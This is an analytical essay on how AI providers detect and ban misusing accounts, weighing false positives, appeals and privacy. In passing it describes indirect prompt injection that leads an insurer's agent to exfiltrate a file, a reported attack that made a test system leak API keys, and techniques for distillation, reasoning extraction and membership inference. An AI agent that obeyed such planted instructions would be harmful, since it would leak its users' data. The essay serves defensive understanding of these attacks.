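In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these characters chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy more messages once they ran out. Anthropic describes the case in its September report on misuse. The studio's instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. Most of the studio's Claude accounts came from relay networks, but a customer with a proper contract could have sent the same requests.

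An insider can misuse access granted for their job. Suppose Chloe, the fraud investigator, asks the fraud model which details make a car accident look staged, then passes the answers to a friend who stages accidents. She might well ask the same question for her work. The insurer can compare her queries with the claims assigned to her, so fifty questions about other investigators' claims would stand out. If she asks only about her own claims, the log will contain very little evidence of misuse.

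An honest user can also cause harm unknowingly, through indirect prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page or document that someone's agent will read. If a claimant's letter contains a hidden instruction to send the file elsewhere, the insurer's agent may follow it, and the records system gives the agent access because its credential is genuine.

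Criminals already use this method to steal credentials. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking attacker planted instructions in the system that an AI vendor used to test models automatically. The system revealed the credentials it held, including working API keys for several providers. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

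Access control can limit what an agent can give away, but it can't stop the agent from being misled. A test system that held only a one-hour token for one model would have been much less useful to an attacker. OWASP also advises owners to have an external way to cut off an agent's tools while staff investigate. A record of which documents the agent read helps staff find the one with the hidden instructions.

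### Attacks made of permitted queries

Some attacks consist entirely of queries the user is allowed to send. Access control can limit how many queries each user makes, reduce the detail in the answers, and record who sent each query. How much each measure helps depends on the attack.

To copy a model, an attacker collects its answers and builds something that gives the same ones. Suppose the insurer lets outside brokers check claims with a simple scoring program, which turns 20 facts about a claim into a probability of fraud, *p*:

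log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

The facts are *x*₁ to *x*₂₀, and the insurer keeps *b* and the 20 weights secret. Each exact score gives a broker one equation in the 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to work out the whole program. No realistic rate limit would prevent that. If the program answers only "investigate" or "don't investigate", each reply contains at most one bit, and the replies together can reveal only the relative sizes of the secret numbers. Working out those 20 ratios to ten bits each takes at least 200 queries, and probably many more.

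Nobody can solve for a large language model's billions of weights this way, so attackers train another model on its answers instead, as in the distillation campaigns. OWASP estimates that the number of queries needed grows with the variety of inputs the copy has to handle. A student model also learns more from a full chain of reasoning than from an answer alone. Anthropic therefore makes Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, but DeepSeek and Moonshot both found ways to recover the full reasoning.

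Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Someone who can see the fraud model's probabilities can compare its score for a letter from a Mr Novak with its scores for similar invented letters. If the real letter scores unusually high, the insurer has probably investigated Mr Novak.

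According to OWASP, this can take a single query for a known target and many for a long list of people. Suppose the test flags 60% of the letters used in training and 5% of other letters. On a list of 10,000 people, of whom the insurer has investigated 100, it flags 60 people correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 11% of flags are correct. But if the attacker already puts the chance that the insurer investigated Mr Novak at 50%, a flag raises it to 92%. A rate limit doesn't protect him, because one query is enough. He is better protected if few people can query the fraud model and its answers leave out the probabilities.

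An attacker can also search for inputs that make a model fail. They change an input, see whether the answer moves in the direction they want, and keep the changes that help. A fraudster could revise a false claim this way until the scoring program passes it. A language model might fail by answering a request it should have refused.

In one such search, an AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, trying a different technique for extracting its reasoning in each. Anthropic reports that the vast majority failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger distillation attack. Under Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5, one account could send that many requests in about three minutes.

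A search like this is easiest to catch while it is going on, because twelve thousand attempts at the same thing form an obvious pattern if the provider can connect them, while the finished attack may need only one request. OWASP warns that checking each input for oddness often fails because attackers design these inputs to look normal, and it recommends also checking each user's whole series of inputs. Spreading the search over many accounts makes the series harder to see, so the provider also has to link those accounts.

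### Watching accounts after login

A provider's log can contain metadata, such as the time, account, network address and number of tokens, as well as content, which is the user's prompts and the model's responses. Metadata may be enough to show that an account is active around the clock or that its requests come from five countries in an hour, but the provider usually needs the content to learn what someone is trying to do.

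Accounts can be linked by what they share, such as a payment card, a device or a route to the internet. In one case, Anthropic found an account that someone had opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. Its logins came through intermediary servers that a banned group of fake accounts had also used. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers and had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had used it to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

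Links between accounts can also be misleading, because honest people share devices and payment cards. According to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, OpenAI began limiting the number of paid accounts on one device or payment card around November 2. This makes running many accounts more expensive, but it could also restrict a family that shares a laptop and a card.

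A provider that has doubts about an account can respond without closing it. OWASP's suggestions include slowing the account down, restricting its tools and watching it more closely. Throttling makes sense when the evidence is weak, because slowing an honest customer down for an hour does much less harm than closing their account. Anthropic can also ask for identity documents when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

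A provider may not know which of a business customer's users broke a rule. Anthropic's *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, an older help page, said that warnings to API customers were based on violations across their entire account. A few abusive visitors to the insurer's chatbot could therefore lead to a warning for the whole company. The insurer can reduce this risk by giving each visitor a separate identifier and blocking abusive visitors itself.

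### How many accounts providers ban, and why

Anthropic's Transparency Hub has the most complete public figures on bans. Anthropic (2025) covers the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) covers the second half, and a July update, also cited as Anthropic (2026), covers the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
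| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from more abuse and how much from better detection. The first figure may also cover fewer kinds of violations than the others, because the 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy, while the later ones also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

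The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026, but the share of bans that were wrongful is probably higher, because many people never appeal. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That estimate is probably too high, since someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The rising success rate could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes or that it was reviewing appeals more generously.

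Most bans never appear in a published case. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing them because it had enough detail to analyse the attackers' methods. It banned more than two million accounts in 2025 alone.

In the published cases, the evidence usually combines several weak clues. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators start with a lead from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners or public sources, then review what the user did and, if they can, identify them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned for running covert propaganda campaigns. Their users wrote in simplified Chinese, asked for comments in English, and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Many Chinese students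 in America might do the same. The stronger evidence was that some users uploaded reports on their own propaganda work, and that fake accounts on X posted text ChatGPT had written for them.

When a provider can't establish a user's intent, it sometimes enforces a simpler rule, such as a regional restriction, because a user's location is much easier to prove than a plan to misuse the work. In May 2026, Anthropic banned two researchers for breaking its rules on supported regions. One was using Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms, and the other was redesigning toxins. Both projects had plausible medical aims, and Anthropic's biology filter let most of the work through, as intended.

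How long abuse lasts before a ban is harder to establish. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Attackers using stolen API keys continued for about three weeks in one case and a month in another. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical. OpenAI's description of the two propaganda groups omits the number of accounts and how long it took to find them.

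### Why an accurate detector still flags honest users

Suppose a public model has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to attackers, and a detector flags 90% of attackers but only 0.1% of honest users. It would flag 9,000 attackers and 99,990 honest users.

If *b* is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, *s* the share of attackers the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest users it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged account belongs to an attacker is

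*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here, about 8% of flagged accounts belong to attackers, so a provider that banned them all would ban 11 honest users for each attacker. The table shows the results for other false-positive rates.

| Honest users wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Chance that a flagged account is an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 47% |
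| 0.001% | About 1,000 | 90% |

Human reviewers can separate the two groups, but at five minutes per account, they would need about 9,100 hours to review the roughly 109,000 accounts flagged at the 0.1% rate. If the detector flags that many every month, the provider needs 57 full-time reviewers.

The problem is worse if the detector judges individual messages. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and each user sends 300 messages a month. About 300,000 honest users would get at least one false flag every month. If the provider waits for a second flag on the same account within the month before acting, only about 450 would be affected. This is a good reason to judge an account by its pattern of use, as Anthropic did with warnings to API customers.

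False flags don't occur at random, although the figure of 450 was calculated as if they did. A virologist or a penetration tester will set off the same detector repeatedly because their ordinary work resembles an attack. 机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works). OpenAI apologized and restored the account after 11 days. Trusted access programmes can reduce such mistakes because the provider learns in advance what a user does for a living.

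A detector's flags are much more likely to be correct when the violation is common. If one new account in five is a bulk-created fake, more than 99% of the accounts flagged by the same detector, with its 0.1% error rate, will be fake. Automatic bans are therefore much easier to defend for fake accounts than for rare and serious crimes, where a person should review the evidence first.

A provider that bans millions of accounts needs a working appeal process. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form. People with consumer accounts can still log in to export their data after a ban for violating the usage policy, so they need not lose their work if the ban was a mistake.

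### What a ban achieves

A banned user who can open another account loses only some time. If the provider takes *d* days to find and ban each account, and the user needs *r* days to get a new one working, the user has access for this share of the time:

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

If the provider takes three weeks to detect the user and the user takes two days to return, the user has access 91% of the time. If the provider cuts detection to two days, this falls to 50%. The provider can also lengthen *r*, the time the user takes to return, for example with stricter sign-up checks or by recognizing the user's new accounts through their links to the old one.

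In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions access to Claude. Anthropic's filter had blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The platform's operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The operator also changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The ban and the filter made Claude less useful to these researchers, but the virus project continued.

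OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban. When OpenAI banned a scam network in Southeast Asia, it also took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return, according to the same report.

When providers find an abusive account, they have to decide whether to ban it immediately or wait until they have found the others connected to it. An immediate ban stops the harm from that account but warns its owner. Anthropic says that, with relay networks, it tries to attribute the accounts to one organization and act against them together. Waiting makes sense when the accounts are collecting training data, because another day adds little to the harm, but it is much harder to justify when someone is using an account to break into a hospital.

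Bans work better against people with something to lose. If Anthropic closed the insurer's account, the claims department would lose a tool it uses every day, and the insurer could hardly come back under a false name. But the customers with the most to lose may also bring in the most money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The estimate comes from Anthropic's filing before its stock market listing, in which the company also warned that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its revenue growth. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to be lenient.

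A ban also doesn't stop a person from doing harm without the model. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over signs of possible violent intentions. More than seven months later, that person carried out a mass shooting. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI's staff had considered referring the account to the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that it had a system for finding banned users who return, but that it discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

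Families' lawsuits make a more serious accusation, reported in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They allege that OpenAI's investigators had found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. No court had ruled on this when OPB reported it. If the allegation is true, detection and review both worked, and the failure came in deciding what to do beyond closing the account.

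### The privacy cost of monitoring

To get better at finding dangerous users, a provider has to know more about all its other users. In the invented example, reviewers would read the conversations of 99,990 honest people to find 9,000 attackers. Some of those conversations would be about illness, debt or a failing marriage. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company monitors use "with privacy safeguards in place", but even careful review involves a stranger reading someone's private messages.

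A provider can also end up monitoring people who never agreed to it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests included internal company documents and working passwords, and they revealed enough for Anthropic to describe several of the users' employers and projects. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model and had no reason to expect an American company to examine their work.

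Some business customers avoid the problem through zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. The insurer might want this for claim letters containing medical details. But the virology platform used the same arrangement to hide what its users were asking. After the ban, those users kept reaching Anthropic's models through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that offering advanced biology capabilities safely requires information about who the user is and some retained data.

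That argument is convincing for a small group of vetted virologists, who can weigh the loss of privacy against access to a better tool. It is weaker for the general public, because most people never ask a question that anyone would need a record of. A provider could keep metadata for everyone, store content only briefly unless an account raises suspicion, and log every time an employee reads a conversation. For document searches, OWASP advises recording identifiers and digital fingerprints of the passages instead of their text, because the log itself could leak. These limits would have made little difference in the orthopoxvirus relay case, because Anthropic could connect the relay to banned accounts by its network route. They would make it harder to detect a scheme like the dating apps, where investigators had to look at what thousands of characters were saying.
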